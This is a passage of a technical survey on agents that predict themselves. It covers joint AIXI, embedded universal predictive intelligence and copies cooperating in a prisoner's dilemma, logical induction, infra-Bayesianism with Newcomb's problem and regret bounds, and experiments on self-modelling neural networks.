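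No program could generate one of these bad sequences, because a slightly longer program could then print each action followed by its copy, and joint AIXI would learn to predict the result. Wyeth and Hutter still let an adversary choose the actions, because joint AIXI's real choices are harder to compute than anything its hypotheses describe, so its prior gives no useful guarantee about what those choices will be.

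A small change to the predictor, called normalisation, removes the failure. Some programs in a universal prior print a finite history and then stop, or run forever without printing anything more, so the probabilities that the next symbol is 0 and that it is 1 add up to less than one. Normalisation divides each probability by their sum. Wyeth and Hutter show that the normalised predictor learns any deterministic environment, whatever actions the agent takes. They doubt that the result extends to environments that involve chance, but the question is open.

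Together, the two results show that the original predictor fails on bad sequences in the copying environment because it keeps assigning substantial probability to there being no further percept. The probability of the wrong percept becomes negligible compared with that of the right one, since otherwise the normalised version would fail too.

Wyeth and Hutter do not know whether joint AIXI's policy would ever produce a bad sequence. The agent chooses its actions to gain reward, not to defeat the predictor as the adversary does. In the copying environment, an agent that eventually outputs only 1s would produce a sequence that a program can generate, so its forecasts would converge. The negative result is a reason to distrust general guarantees for joint AIXI, but only weak evidence that the agent would behave badly.

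### Universes that contain the agent

Meulemans and colleagues also use one prior for actions and percepts, but they choose hypotheses that can describe the agent itself. In their framework, embedded universal predictive intelligence, each hypothesis is a universe that specifies how the agent acts and how everything around it, including any other agents, responds. The agent derives a self-model, P(a | h), and an environment model, P(e | h, a), from its weighted mixture of universes. Its embedded best response is the policy with the highest expected reward according to the environment model.

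When an agent predicts its own actions, the universe it has to predict depends on its prior, because a different prior would lead it to act differently. The class of universes must therefore contain the universe that results when an agent uses a mixture over that class as its prior. AIXI's environment, by contrast, stays the same whatever prior AIXI has.

One way to build such a class is to extend the method of reflective oracles. Meulemans and colleagues also offer an alternative, the reflective universal inductor, which is a predictor that mixes the forecasts of all programs of a certain kind. Each program can query the predictor itself to check whether it gives the next bit a probability above p after a certain history. As with a reflective oracle, the answer may be random if the probability equals p. Meulemans and colleagues prove that such a predictor exists for every suitable prior,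 but it is unclear whether each prior has only one.

The inductor is closer to ordinary universal prediction than a reflective oracle is. When a program may never produce its next bit, the inductor leaves out the missing probability instead of dividing it between 0 and 1. However, all agents have to use the same prior. Each program can also make only a limited number of queries per bit, so an agent can't plan over an unlimited future, though it can plan further ahead as time goes on.

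### How an action becomes evidence

Suppose an agent and its neighbour each run one of two programs, A or B, and the agent doesn't know which program either of them runs. With independent priors, the four combinations each have probability 0.25. If the agent then observes itself acting as only A would, it learns nothing about its neighbour. Now suppose the agent thinks that they both probably came from the same factory, so it assigns probability 0.45 to both running A, 0.45 to both running B, and 0.05 to each of the two mixed combinations. Learning that it runs A now raises the probability that its neighbour runs A from 0.5 to 0.9.

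Meulemans and colleagues measure this "functional similarity" by comparing the probability of a universe with the product of the separate probabilities of its policy and its environment:

log₂(w(π, ν) / (w(π) × w(ν)))

For AA this is log₂(0.45/0.25), or about 0.85 bits. The linked prior lowers a standard upper limit on total forecasting error by the same amount, from 2 bits to about 1.15. When the two programs differ, as in AB, the linked prior raises the limit from 2 bits to about 4.3.

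They argue that an agent that prefers simple hypotheses should expect such links between policies and environments. If a typical agent takes 100 bits to describe, a universe with two different agents takes about 200, but one with two copies of the same agent takes little more than 100, because the second description can refer back to the first. They also prove that a prior based on program length always links policies to environments, whatever the programming language.

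That proof does not show that copies are likely. A universe with two copies of an agent is far more probable than a universe with any particular pair of different agents, but there are about 2^100 different agents of that length, and their combined weight may well exceed the weight of the copy. Which is greater depends on how short the instruction to repeat an agent is in the chosen language.

### The prisoner's dilemma between copies

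The links can change what an agent does. In the version of the prisoner's dilemma that Meulemans and colleagues use, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. Suppose an agent thinks that its opponent is an exact copy with probability β. A copy will do whatever the agent does. Otherwise the opponent cooperates with probability c, whatever the agent does. The expected payoffs are

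cooperate: 2β + 2(1 − β)c

defect: 1 + 2(1 − β)c

The value of cooperating minus the value of defecting is 2β − 1, so the agent cooperates if β is above 1/2, whatever the value of c. For example, if c is 1/2 and β is 0.2, cooperating is worth 1.2 and defecting 1.8. If β is 0.8 instead, the two values are reversed.

Meulemans and colleagues then let two such agents play repeatedly without telling them that they are copies. Each cares only about the current round, so fear of retaliation doesn't affect its choices. Suppose each starts with a 10% probability that the other is a copy, and thinks that an unrelated opponent would defect with probability 1/2 in each of the first few rounds. Both defect in the first round. Each agent then raises its probability that the other is a copy, because a copy was certain to match its action, whereas an unrelated opponent had only an even chance of doing so.

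| Rounds of mutual defection so far | Probability that the other is a copy | Next action |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | defect |
| 1 | 18% | defect |
| 2 | 31% | defect |
| 3 | 47% | defect |
| 4 | 64% | cooperate |

From the fifth round on, both agents always cooperate, because each further match strengthens the evidence that the opponent is a copy. But the outcome depends on the prior. If the agents thought that 20% of unrelated opponents always defect, mutual defection could never raise the probability that the opponent is a copy above about 36%, and both would defect forever.

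### Embedded equilibria

Mutual cooperation in a single round of this game is not a Nash equilibrium. Meulemans and colleagues define a different kind of equilibrium for agents whose beliefs link their own actions to those of others. A set of policies and beliefs is an ε-subjective embedded equilibrium if two conditions hold for each agent:

- Its policy is an embedded best response according to its own beliefs.
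- The probability it gives to any event in the course of play differs from the true probability by at most ε.

They prove that agents reach such an equilibrium in infinitely repeated games where everyone sees all past actions and knows their own payoffs. Each agent must play an embedded best response, and its prior must contain a grain of truth about the actual universe. The prior must also give every possible history and action a positive probability, which they call a grain of uncertainty. Then, for any ε > 0, there is a time after which the agents' policies and beliefs form an ε-subjective embedded equilibrium for the rest of the game, with probability above 1 − ε.

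If the agents' priors treat the players' policies as independent, the theorem reduces to Kalai and Lehrer's result that play comes close to a Nash equilibrium. If the priors link the policies, permanent cooperation and permanent defection can both be equilibria, as the two versions of the example show. The theorem therefore guarantees that the agents' forecasts become accurate, but not that they do well. In more general environments, where agents see different parts of what happens, Meulemans and colleagues prove convergence to a weaker equilibrium that allows for private but related information.

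Agents in a subjective equilibrium may have different views of what would happen if one of them acted otherwise. In an embedded equilibrium, all the agents share one view of this. Play provably comes close to an embedded equilibrium if all the agents have the same mixture of universes.

### Beliefs about actions never taken

If two agents keep cooperating forever, each becomes almost certain that it will not defect. The conditional probability that the other agent defects, given that it defects itself, then approaches 0/0, which also caused trouble in the five-and-ten problem. Meulemans and colleagues deal with this by giving defection smaller and smaller positive probabilities and finding the value that the conditional probability approaches.

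The answer depends on which series of beliefs one takes. Suppose an agent assigns probability 1 − δ to mutual cooperation, where δ is tiny. If it assigns the remaining δ entirely to mutual defection, defecting is worth 1 and cooperating is worth 2. If it assigns δ entirely to the case where it defects alone, defecting is worth 3. As δ shrinks to zero, both series approach certainty that both agents will cooperate. An agent can't learn which series is right by observing mutual cooperation, yet only the first makes cooperation the better choice.

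The problem is worse if the agents also have to learn the rewards. Meulemans and colleagues prove that in such settings any deterministic policies, however foolish, form a subjective embedded equilibrium for some choice of beliefs. For example, an agent may believe that any departure from its routine would bring the lowest possible reward forever, so it never departs and never finds out that it is wrong. The same result holds for decoupled agents and subjective Nash equilibria. One can therefore infer very little about behaviour from the fact that it is a subjective equilibrium, unless one also restricts the beliefs.

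Meulemans and colleagues conclude that agents need to explore. A Bayesian agent with a broad prior already explores to some extent, because information can improve its later choices. But it won't try an action it believes to be catastrophic. Thompson sampling makes decoupled agents explore more, but researchers have yet to adapt it to agents with linked beliefs.

### Is evidence enough?

Defenders of causal decision theory, which rates an act by what it would cause, object to this way of choosing. The copy is in another room, and nothing the agent does will change the copy's action. Whatever the copy does, the agent gets 1 more by defecting than by cooperating. On this view, the agent mistakes evidence that its opponent will cooperate for a way to make it cooperate.

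Meulemans and colleagues acknowledge that the link is informational and not causal, but they give two reasons for using evidential decision theory. It opens up new ways for agents to cooperate, and it suits current prediction models, which estimate conditional probabilities and don't easily represent interventions. These are reasons to study such agents, but a defender of causal decision theory can accept both and still object.

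If the copies are exact and deterministic and have the same history, they cannot act differently, so the payoffs of 3 and 0 will never occur. The agent knows this, so it has no reason to defect in the hope of getting the 3.

The objection is stronger when the link is only a guess. Suppose an agent starts with a 60% probability that its opponent is a copy, but the opponent is a program that always cooperates. The agent cooperates in the first round, sees its opponent do the same, and becomes more confident that it faces a copy. It keeps cooperating, earning 2 a round, and never discovers that it could earn 3 by defecting. Its forecasts of what actually happens are correct, and it is in a subjective embedded equilibrium. But it is wrong about what would happen if it defected, and even an evidential decision theorist who knew the opponent's program would advise it to defect.

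A decoupled agent can reach the same behaviour by a different mistake. Meulemans and colleagues describe one whose prior includes an environment that copies its action, like the environment that joint AIXI can fail to learn. If it gives this environment enough weight, it cooperates with another agent of the same kind because it falsely believes that its cooperation *causes* its opponent to cooperate. An observer could not tell these agents from embedded agents by watching them play. Meulemans and colleagues argue that the embedded agents' prior is easier to justify. A preference for simplicity supports the hypothesis of two identical agents, but a copying environment seems ad hoc.

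An agent can also keep a joint model of actions and percepts but remove the evidential step, updating its weights only on percepts, as causal decision theory recommends. Wyeth and Hutter describe a mixture of this kind, made from the environment half of each joint hypothesis. This mixture assigns any sequence of percepts at least a fixed fraction of the probability that AIXI's mixture assigns, so it avoids joint AIXI's failure in the copying environment.

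### An agent made of bits

All of these agents take turns with their environment, which in effect does not change while they compute. The theorems about them therefore do not cover the running effect, in which the time and energy of computing change the outcome.

Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring proposed a more radical model in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (2012). According to Wyeth and Hutter, it comes in several degrees, and in the most extreme one the agent is only a collection of bits on the tape of the machine that computes its universe. Its thinking is then part of the same computation as everything else, so the world need not pause while it thinks. Wyeth and Hutter accept that this seems to capture every problem of embeddedness, but they are not convinced that a theory with so few assumptions can be useful for understanding intelligence.

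## What can a predictor guarantee without an exact self-model?

Most guarantees for agents that predict their own actions require a grain of truth, meaning that the prior gives some probability to the true universe, including the agent. An agent that cannot simulate itself in advance may have no hypothesis that describes this universe. Two theories require weaker conditions. In logical induction, a predictor's beliefs only have to withstand every betting strategy that a fast enough program could follow. In infra-Bayesianism, a hypothesis can describe some features of the world and leave the rest open, so it can be true without containing an exact model of the predictor.

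### Beliefs as prices

Standard probability theory has no place for logical uncertainty, such as not knowing the result of an unfinished calculation. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen et al., 2016) gives the example of the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If the claim is true, it follows from 1 + 1 = 2. By the laws of probability, a conclusion is at least as probable as whatever it follows from, so an ideal Bayesian would have to be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2.

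Their alternative treats probabilities as prices. A share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 70 cents stands for a probability of 70%. Each day a slow theorem-prover publishes the sentences it has proved so far, and the predictor sets a new price for every sentence. Traders then buy and sell at those prices. A trader is a rule that sets how many shares to buy or sell each day, given all prices through that day. A trader is efficient if the time needed to compute its strategy for day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n.

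Garrabrant and colleagues value a trader's holdings under every way of marking sentences true or false that fits the theorems published so far. A trader exploits the predictor if these valuations never fall below some fixed level but have no upper limit. Suppose the predictor prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents forever, a trader buys one share a day, and the proof appears on day 10. Before then, the trader's lowest valuation is a loss of $4.50, the price of nine shares that might be worthless. From day 10 every share is worth a dollar, so the trader is $5 ahead that day and $50 ahead on day 100.

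A predictor is a logical inductor if it meets the logical induction criterion, which is that no efficient trader can exploit it. The criterion weakens an older requirement that a rational person's bets should never guarantee her a loss. That requirement is too strong for anyone who doesn't know every logical fact, because a bookmaker who knows one they don't can always win.

A trader can correct mistakes without a model of the world. If "A" and "not not A" have different prices, a trader can buy the cheaper one and sell the other without knowing what A means. Each trader corrects one kind of mistake, and the predictor's beliefs combine the corrections. For example, suppose a slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but no general proof of this exists. For large enough n, a logical inductor is nearly certain by day n that the program will output 0, 1 or 2 on input n, even if running it on that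 input would take centuries. The inductor can therefore predict some features of a calculation without simulating it.

Garrabrant and colleagues also construct an algorithm that meets the criterion. Each day it pools the strategies of a growing number of traders, each with a limited budget. It then searches for prices at which the pool can gain at most 2^−n dollars on day n, whatever turns out to be true. These amounts add up to $1, so the pool cannot exploit the prices. If any efficient trader could exploit them, the pool could too, so no efficient trader can.

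The proof that suitable prices exist uses Brouwer's theorem, as the proof for elections does. It applies the theorem to a function that raises the price of every sentence the pool would buy and lowers the price of every sentence it would sell, keeping prices between $0 and $1. At a fixed point, the pool buys only at $1 and sells only at $0, and neither trade can make a profit. The theorem requires the function to be continuous, so each trader's orders have to change gradually as prices change.

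### "My price for this sentence today is below 0.5"

A predictor with beliefs about all sentences has to price some that refer to its own prices. Let S be the sentence "the price of S on day n is below 0.5", with a new version for each day. If the price is below 0.5, S is true and a share is worth a dollar. If the price is 0.5 or higher, S is false and a share is worth nothing. No price is correct, as with the switch that goes up whenever the announced probability of "up" is below 1/2.

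The price nevertheless tends to 0.5. Suppose it were 0.45 or less on infinitely many days. A trader could buy a share on one such day, wait until the theorem-prover confirmed that day's S, and then buy again the next time the price was that low. Each purchase would gain at least 55 cents, and the trader would never have more than 45 cents at risk. Its gains would have no limit, which the criterion rules out. If the price were 0.55 or more on infinitely many days, a trader could sell shares in the same way and keep at least 55 cents each time. The same argument works for any margin around 0.5, however small.

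The traders can't undermine this result because their trades must vary continuously with the price. A trader that bought a whole share at any price below 0.5 and sold one at any other price would trade at every price, leaving none where the market could settle. A permitted trader might buy a whole share at 0.45, less at higher prices, and nothing at 0.49. In effect, traders can distinguish prices only to a limited precision, and the price settles too close to 0.5 for them to distinguish which side it is on.

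However, the inductor never becomes certain about S on the day in question. That day's S is either true or false, and anyone who calculates the price to enough decimal places, finding 0.4999998 or 0.5000001, can tell which. The inductor still gives S a probability of about 50%, so its squared error is about 0.25 every day. It can't do better by moving the price, because a clearly higher price would make S false and a clearly lower one would make S true. A reflective oracle handles a similar case by answering at random, whereas the inductor can be deterministic.

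The same holds for other thresholds. Garrabrant and colleagues imagine a friend with a precise brain scanner who asks how likely it is that, at 10 a.m. tomorrow, you will give this very claim a probability below 80%. Becoming confident in the claim gives you reason to doubt it, and doubting it gives you reason to believe it. Your probability would end up so close to 80% that you could not tell which side of 80% the scanner would show.

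Most questions about the inductor's own prices are easier. Suppose the inductor must judge each day whether its price for some other sentence is between 0.7 and 0.8. Over time, its confidence that the answer is yes approaches 1 if that price is 0.73 and 0 if it is 0.65. The guarantee excludes thin bands around 0.7 and 0.8, which narrow over time. The price of S ends up inside the band around its own threshold, so the inductor's uncertainty about S does not contradict the guarantee.

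### Trust in later prices

A logical inductor cannot run all its later calculations in advance, but it can still have reasonable beliefs about their results. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that its price for a sentence today approaches the price it expects to set later. Suppose it thinks there is a 60% chance that its price will be 0.9 in a month and a 40% chance that it will be 0.2. Its price today should then be about

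0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.62

It will not, in the long run, price a sentence at 0.3 while expecting to price it at 0.9 tomorrow.

The inductor also trusts its later beliefs. Its current probability for a sentence, conditional on it later giving that sentence a probability above 95%, is at least about 95%. Human mathematicians usually trust their later reasoning in this way, although Gödel and others showed that a formal proof system cannot have strong forms of such trust in itself.

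The inductor's trust in its later self has a sensible exception. An example is the sentence "my price for this sentence next month will be below 0.5". Given that next month's price will be exactly 0.5, the sentence is false, so the inductor gives it a probability near 0 and does not defer to its later self. Given only that the price will be extremely close to 0.5, the inductor gives it a probability of about 0.5. Garrabrant and colleagues state their theorem with conditions that shade gradually from true to false, because it would be false with sharp ones.

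### What logical induction leaves out

All these guarantees hold only eventually. A price may be badly wrong on any particular day, and no algorithm can calculate in general how long to wait. Suppose one could calculate, for any sentence and any margin, a day after which the price must stay within that margin of 1 if the sentence is provable. The price of an unprovable sentence always ends up short of 1 by some fixed amount, so for a small enough margin it would fall outside the margin after the calculated day. One could then decide whether any sentence is provable by searching for a proof and for such a failure at the same time, but no algorithm can decide this for every sentence.

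Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". They defend it by arguing that ideal theories of prediction have inspired useful methods before, such as combining the forecasts of many experts. They suggest trying a small set of fast traders in a limited field, but leave open whether this would work.

The theory also does not cover actions, since a logical inductor does not choose what to think about or what to do. A programmer could add a rule that picks the act with the best consequences according to the inductor's conditional probabilities, but this would bring back the five-and-ten problem. If the inductor becomes certain that the agent will take the five, a bet on what happens if it takes the ten never pays out. Traders then cannot profit by correcting a false belief about the ten, so the criterion does not rule out that belief.

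Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge this gap and illustrate it with Fermat's last theorem. In 1993 a mathematician could say what would follow if the theorem were false, for instance that certain unusual elliptic curves exist. Once the theorem was proved a year later, standard logic allowed any conclusion to be drawn from the assumption that it was false. They expect a logical inductor to have reasonable beliefs about such suppositions while the question is open, but they have no proof that it does.

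### Hypotheses that leave things open

Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel developed infra-Bayesianism for agents that act. The *infra-Bayesianism* entry in nLab, an online mathematical encyclopedia, describes it as a theory of reinforcement learning for cases where the true distribution may lie outside the agent's models. In the theory's simpler form, a hypothesis is a credal set, which *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* defines as a closed, convex set of probability distributions.

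Suppose a delivery robot knows that a lift works at least 90% of the time, but knows nothing about the people in the building. An ordinary Bayesian hypothesis must give exact probabilities for everything the robot might see, including how the people behave. The robot can instead use a credal set containing every distribution in which the lift works with a probability of at least 0.9. This hypothesis can be true even if the people are far too complex for the robot to model.

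A credal set also helps when the agent is too complex to model. Joint AIXI could fail to learn that the reward always copied its last action, because its hypotheses had to predict the actions as well. A credal set can contain every distribution in which the reward copies the action, so it includes the true one however the agent chooses its actions.

An infra-Bayesian agent rates each option by its lowest expected value over the set and takes the option with the highest rating. If delivering by lift is worth 10 when the lift works and 0 when it doesn't, and delivering by stairs is always worth 8, the lift's rating is 0.9 × 10 = 9 and the robot takes the lift. If the robot knew only that the lift works at least 70% of the time, the lift's rating would be 7, and the robot would take the stairs.

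Choosing by the worst case complicates learning. Suppose an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown mixture. If a drawn ball is yellow, you win. If it isn't, you win by naming its colour. The best plan in the worst case is to name black, since you then win with 60 of the 90 balls whatever the mixture. Naming red might win with only 30. But suppose you learn that the ball isn't yellow and update each distribution separately by Bayes' law. Your worst-case probability of winning is now 0 if you name black, because there may be no black balls, and 1/3 if you name red. You would therefore abandon your plan and name red.

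The correct update rule also records how much the agent could have expected to win under each distribution in the cases that did not occur. A mixture with no black balls is bad for someone who names black, but it gave her a good chance of winning with yellow. When that chance is counted, she still names black. The agent therefore evaluates a whole policy, including what it would have done or received in other cases, and not just its next act.

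### Newcomb's problem

Evaluating policies matters when the environment responds to them. In Newcomb's problem, an agent can take either an opaque box alone or both that box and a clear one that holds $1,000. A reliable predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, and left it empty otherwise. A decoupled agent treats the contents as independent of its policy and takes both boxes.

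Suppose the predictor is never wrong. An infra-Bayesian agent can use a hypothesis with two possible environments, one in which the opaque box is full and one in which it is empty. Judging each choice by its worst case alone gives the wrong answer, because taking only the opaque box would bring nothing if it were empty. Kosoy and Appel's solution, which they call Nirvana, is to assign an infinite reward to any history in which the agent does something other than what the predictor foresaw. The agent does not expect to receive this reward. Since it looks for the worst case, the infinite reward makes it disregard these impossible histories.

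| Policy | Opaque box full | Opaque box empty | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take only the opaque box | $1,000,000 | impossible, counts as infinite | $1,000,000 |
| Take both boxes | impossible, counts as infinite | $1,000 | $1,000 |

The agent takes only the opaque box and gets the million. It does not need to simulate the predictor or know how it works. We can describe a counterpredictive device the same way by treating the agent's forecast as an act. The agent can then know that any specific forecast it makes will be false, and will decline to make one if being wrong carries a penalty.

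The method fails in some versions of the problem, such as when both boxes are clear and the predictor fills the large one only if it foresees that the agent would take that box alone on seeing it full. If an agent has this policy but the predictor foresaw the opposite, the large box is empty. The agent never sees a full box, so it never contradicts the prediction, and the infinite reward does not apply. The worst case is therefore $1,000 both for this policy and for taking both boxes on seeing the large one full, so the agent has no reason to prefer the policy that would bring it the million. A small chance that the large box is full by mistake would fix this, because the agent could then contradict the prediction with positive probability.

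### What an infra-Bayesian agent can learn

According to *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism*, the main motivation for infra-Bayesianism was to find performance guarantees for general environments. The usual measure is regret, the difference between what an agent could have received if it had known the true hypothesis from the start and what it actually received.

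Kosoy (2025), in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, studies an agent that repeatedly chooses among several options, called arms. Each arm has a fixed credal set that the agent does not know. After each choice, an adversary picks any distribution from the chosen arm's set. For certain classes of hypotheses, Kosoy gives an algorithm whose total regret over n rounds grows roughly like √n, so the average regret per round shrinks towards zero.

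*Linear infra-Bayesian Bandits* reports that regret bounds for learning with credal sets depend on properties of the sets that have no counterpart in the classical theory. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* also includes lower bounds on regret, which no algorithm can beat.

Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, extend such results to a much wider range of problems, including a form of reinforcement learning in which the agent's actions change its situation. Their upper and lower bounds on regret do not match, but they are close enough to determine which classes of hypotheses an agent can learn at a rate that is a power of the number of rounds. Appel and Kosoy do not address how much computation this would take.

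In one class of hypotheses in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, a hypothesis needs to make a prediction about only one action in each situation. It recommends that action and sets a minimum for the average of the reward plus a score for the next situation. *New Paper: Infra-Bayesian Decision-Estimation Theory*, a post announcing the work, adds that the algorithm forms its beliefs in a way that resembles logical induction and then acts on them. The two theories may therefore be more closely related than their starting points suggest.

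*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) reports the advantage described in its title, as one would expect, since these agents choose by the worst case. The comparison does not show how they perform on average.

Worst-case reasoning can be too cautious if the agent considers only a broad hypothesis. Suppose this hypothesis is that arm A gives an average reward between 0.4 and 0.9, and arm B always gives 0.5. The agent can pull B forever and have no regret by this measure, even if A would have given 0.9 every time. But the agent can also consider the narrower hypothesis that A's average reward is 0.9. If that hypothesis is also true, a guarantee that covers it requires the agent to get close to 0.9.

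One can also object that the theory only moves the original problem, because at least one of the agent's hypotheses must still be true. Appel and Kosoy claim only that this condition is much weaker and more realistic than the usual one. That seems right, but weaker hypotheses bring weaker guarantees. For example, a hypothesis that rules nothing out is always true, but it gives the agent no reason to prefer any action.

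### Which computations is the world running?

The credal sets described so far apply to an agent that is separate from its environment and exchanges actions and observations with it. Kosoy and Appel's *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* removes this separation. Its hypotheses jointly describe the results of computations and the physical state of the universe. A mathematical operation called the bridge transform then determines, roughly, which computations the universe is running. An agent can use it to locate itself in the world by finding where the universe runs the agent's own program.

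A calculator on a desk multiplies 17 by 23. Suppose a hypothesis doesn't specify the product, but says that the display shows 391 if the product is 391 and 401 if the product is 401. Under this hypothesis, the universe runs the multiplication, because a physical fact depends on the result. A stone on the same desk would be the same whatever the product was, so it gives no reason to think the universe runs the multiplication.

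This test requires a hypothesis that leaves the result open without assigning it probabilities. The bridge transform is useless with ordinary Bayesian hypotheses, since it then implies that more or less every program is always running. The agent must likewise leave its own future choices open, or it cannot meaningfully ask what would happen if it chose differently. This is close to Levi's view that people assign no probabilities to the options they are choosing between, though here the requirement serves to make the mathematics work.

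The approach also handles an exact copy of the agent in another room, a case Self-AIXI could not handle with its independent priors. What happens in both rooms depends on the output of the same program, so the agent can take into account that its copy will act as it does.

In a later review of *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, Kosoy identifies the theory's conflict with human preferences as the strongest objection to it. Under its "monotonicity principle", an agent cannot consider it bad for the universe to run an additional computation. Most people would consider it bad if the computation amounted to someone's suffering. Kosoy writes that every known solution "requires biting a strange philosophical bullet", but still considers the theory the best guess about how an agent should reason about a world that contains the agent. Kosoy also reports little progress on the open problems in the year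 after publication, and no new difficulties.

### The three effects compared

Logical induction and infra-Bayesianism both deal with the content effect, but they represent much less of the running and learning effects.

| Effect | Logical induction | Infra-Bayesianism |
|---|---|---|
| Content | yes, in sentences about its own prices | yes, if the forecast is one of the agent's actions |
| Running | no | only as a range left open |
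| Learning | only as changes in its own later prices | only as a range left open |

A logical inductor can estimate how long its own calculations will take, because that is a fact about a program. But the time and energy it spends pricing a sentence do not affect whether the sentence is true. Garrabrant and colleagues mention that the sentences could instead describe physical data, such as the bits of a webcam image, but do not develop the idea. The results about later prices cover how learning affects the inductor's beliefs, but not how it affects the machine that runs the inductor.

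The server that forecasts its own load shows what leaving a range open can achieve. Suppose the forecasting program doesn't know exactly how much load it adds, only that the amount u is between 5 and 15 units. A forecast of p then produces a load of

60 + u − (p − 50)/2

The forecast with the smallest worst-case error is 63.3. The load will then be between 58.3 and 68.3, so the error is at most 5. If refining the model raises the program's use from 10 to 14 units, as before, the forecast is wrong by 4, which is still within the guarantee, even though the program has no model of how learning changed it. The program would have to know its new usage to find the exactly correct forecast.

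This protection works only if the range is wide enough. If learning raised the program's usage to 20 units, the error would be 10, and the guarantee would no longer apply. Infra-Bayesian physicalism could in principle do better, because its hypotheses include both physical states and the programs that run in them, so a hypothesis could link a processor's load to the program it is running. But the 2025 learning guarantees apply to simpler settings that don't include the agent's own hardware.

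## Does learning to model itself change a neural network?

The same weights (the numbers that training adjusts) can produce both a neural network's behaviour and its predictions about itself, so learning to predict itself better may change what the network does. In *Unexpected Benefits of Self-Modeling in Neural Systems*, Premakumar, Vaiana and colleagues (2024) looked for this effect by giving classifiers a second task.

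A classifier passes its input through layers of simple units. Each unit produces a number, its activity, and the final layer turns the activity of the layer before it into a classification. Premakumar and colleagues gave the final layer extra outputs that had to predict the activity of chosen units earlier in the network. Training then reduced

total error = w_c × classification error + w_s × average of (â − a)²

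Here a is a unit's actual activity, â is the network's prediction of it, and w_c and w_s set the importance of the two tasks.

### Two ways to reduce the error

Since the activity a and the prediction â both depend on the network's weights, training can reduce the error by improving the prediction or by making the activity easier to predict. Suppose a unit has an activity of 2 and the network always predicts half of the activity. The prediction is 1, so the squared error is 1. If training raises the factor from 0.5 to 0.75, the prediction becomes 1.5 and the error falls to 0.25. If training instead halves the activity to 1, the prediction becomes 0.5 and the error also falls to 0.25, although the self-model is no better.

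Premakumar and colleagues proposed that networks take the second route as well as the first, and become simpler as a result. They tested this on handwritten digits (MNIST), small colour pictures of ten kinds of object (CIFAR-10) and film reviews (IMDB), training each version of each network ten times.

They measured complexity in two ways. One is the spread of the weights in the final layer. A narrow spread means that many weights are close to zero, so some signals barely affect the network's output. The other is the real log canonical threshold (RLCT), which they interpret as the number of parameters a network effectively uses. They removed the self-modelling outputs before measuring so that all the networks they compared had the same structure.

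| Task | Values of w_s | Spread of final weights | RLCT | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 1 to 50 | narrower, usually more so as w_s rises | lower, more so as w_s rises | little change in most networks |
| Pictures | 0.5 to 2 | narrower, with no steady trend | lower, more so as w_s rises | no improvement |
| Film reviews | 100 and 500 | narrower, more so as w_s rises | lower, more so as w_s rises | slightly higher |

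Premakumar and colleagues show the sizes of these reductions only in graphs. The clearest exceptions are the two smallest digit networks, with 64 and 128 units in the predicted layer. When w_s was 20 or 50, these networks often failed to learn the digits, and their RLCT values made no sense because training had not reached a minimum of the error. The RLCT is also hard to estimate. Premakumar and colleagues chose the estimation settings by judging curves by eye, and one standard check on the sampling gave low values.

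### Is it ordinary regularisation?

Regularisation is any technique that pushes training towards simpler solutions. The best-known kind, weight decay, penalises large weights directly. *Self-prediction acts as an emergent regularizer*, a post about these experiments, points out that self-modelling differs from weight decay because its effect on the weights depends on the activity that the data produce.

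A reader of the post suggested a closer comparison, with activation regularisation, a standard way to keep activity small. If the network always guesses that its activity a is zero, the self-modelling error is a², the same penalty that activation regularisation uses. Training would then shrink the activity even though the network had no self-model. The researchers agreed that they should compare the two methods but had not yet done so.

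The design of the digit networks makes this objection stronger. Their final layer receives the very activity it has to predict, so it could predict perfectly by copying. The post reports that the weights moved towards copying but stopped short of it. If w is the factor by which a unit's prediction multiplies its activity, as in the example above, the error is

(w − 1)² × a²

For any fixed w other than 1, this penalizes activity, so a network can do well on the second task without representing anything about how it works.

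However, shrinking the activity would not by itself explain the narrower spread of the final weights. If the activity halves, those weights have to double to produce equally strong outputs, which would widen their spread. Activation regularisation could still explain the result if the networks also became less confident in their classifications, but only the missing comparison can show whether it does.

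In a later comment on *Self-prediction acts as an emergent regularizer*, another reader suggested that the digit networks were far larger than their task required. On this view, self-prediction took up spare capacity that the networks would otherwise have used to memorise quirks of the training examples, and many other tasks might have the same effect. The reader also noticed that Premakumar and colleagues report how well the networks classified but not how well they predicted themselves. Without that figure, one can't tell how much the networks modelled themselves as they became simpler.

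### What a clean test needs

A network's error in predicting itself can fall because its self-model improves or because the network becomes simpler to predict. Suppose the error falls from 10 to 4 during training. To separate the two causes, researchers can save a copy of the network from the start of training, freeze its weights, and train a new predictor on it with the same capacity and number of examples as the self-model had. If the new predictor's error also reaches 4, a better model is enough to explain the whole fall. If it gets no lower than 7, the remaining fall from 7 to 4 probably came from changes in the network being predicted.

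Learning to classify could have caused those changes too. The researchers would therefore train new predictors on frozen copies of two trained networks, one that learned to model itself and one that learned only to classify. If self-modelling makes a network easier to predict, the new predictor should make smaller errors on the first copy. The errors should be measured relative to how much each network's activity varies, because halving all activity reduces the squared error to a quarter without making the pattern any simpler.

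Another control would be to give a network a second task that is equally difficult but doesn't involve self-modelling. For example, it could learn to predict the activity of a different, frozen network that receives the same picture. It can't make that target simpler, so if its own complexity still falls as much as a self-modelling network's, the extra work is responsible for the drop. The tasks must be matched carefully, since a network may be able to copy its own activity in one step but has to compute another network's. Premakumar and colleagues compared their networks only with networks that had no second task.

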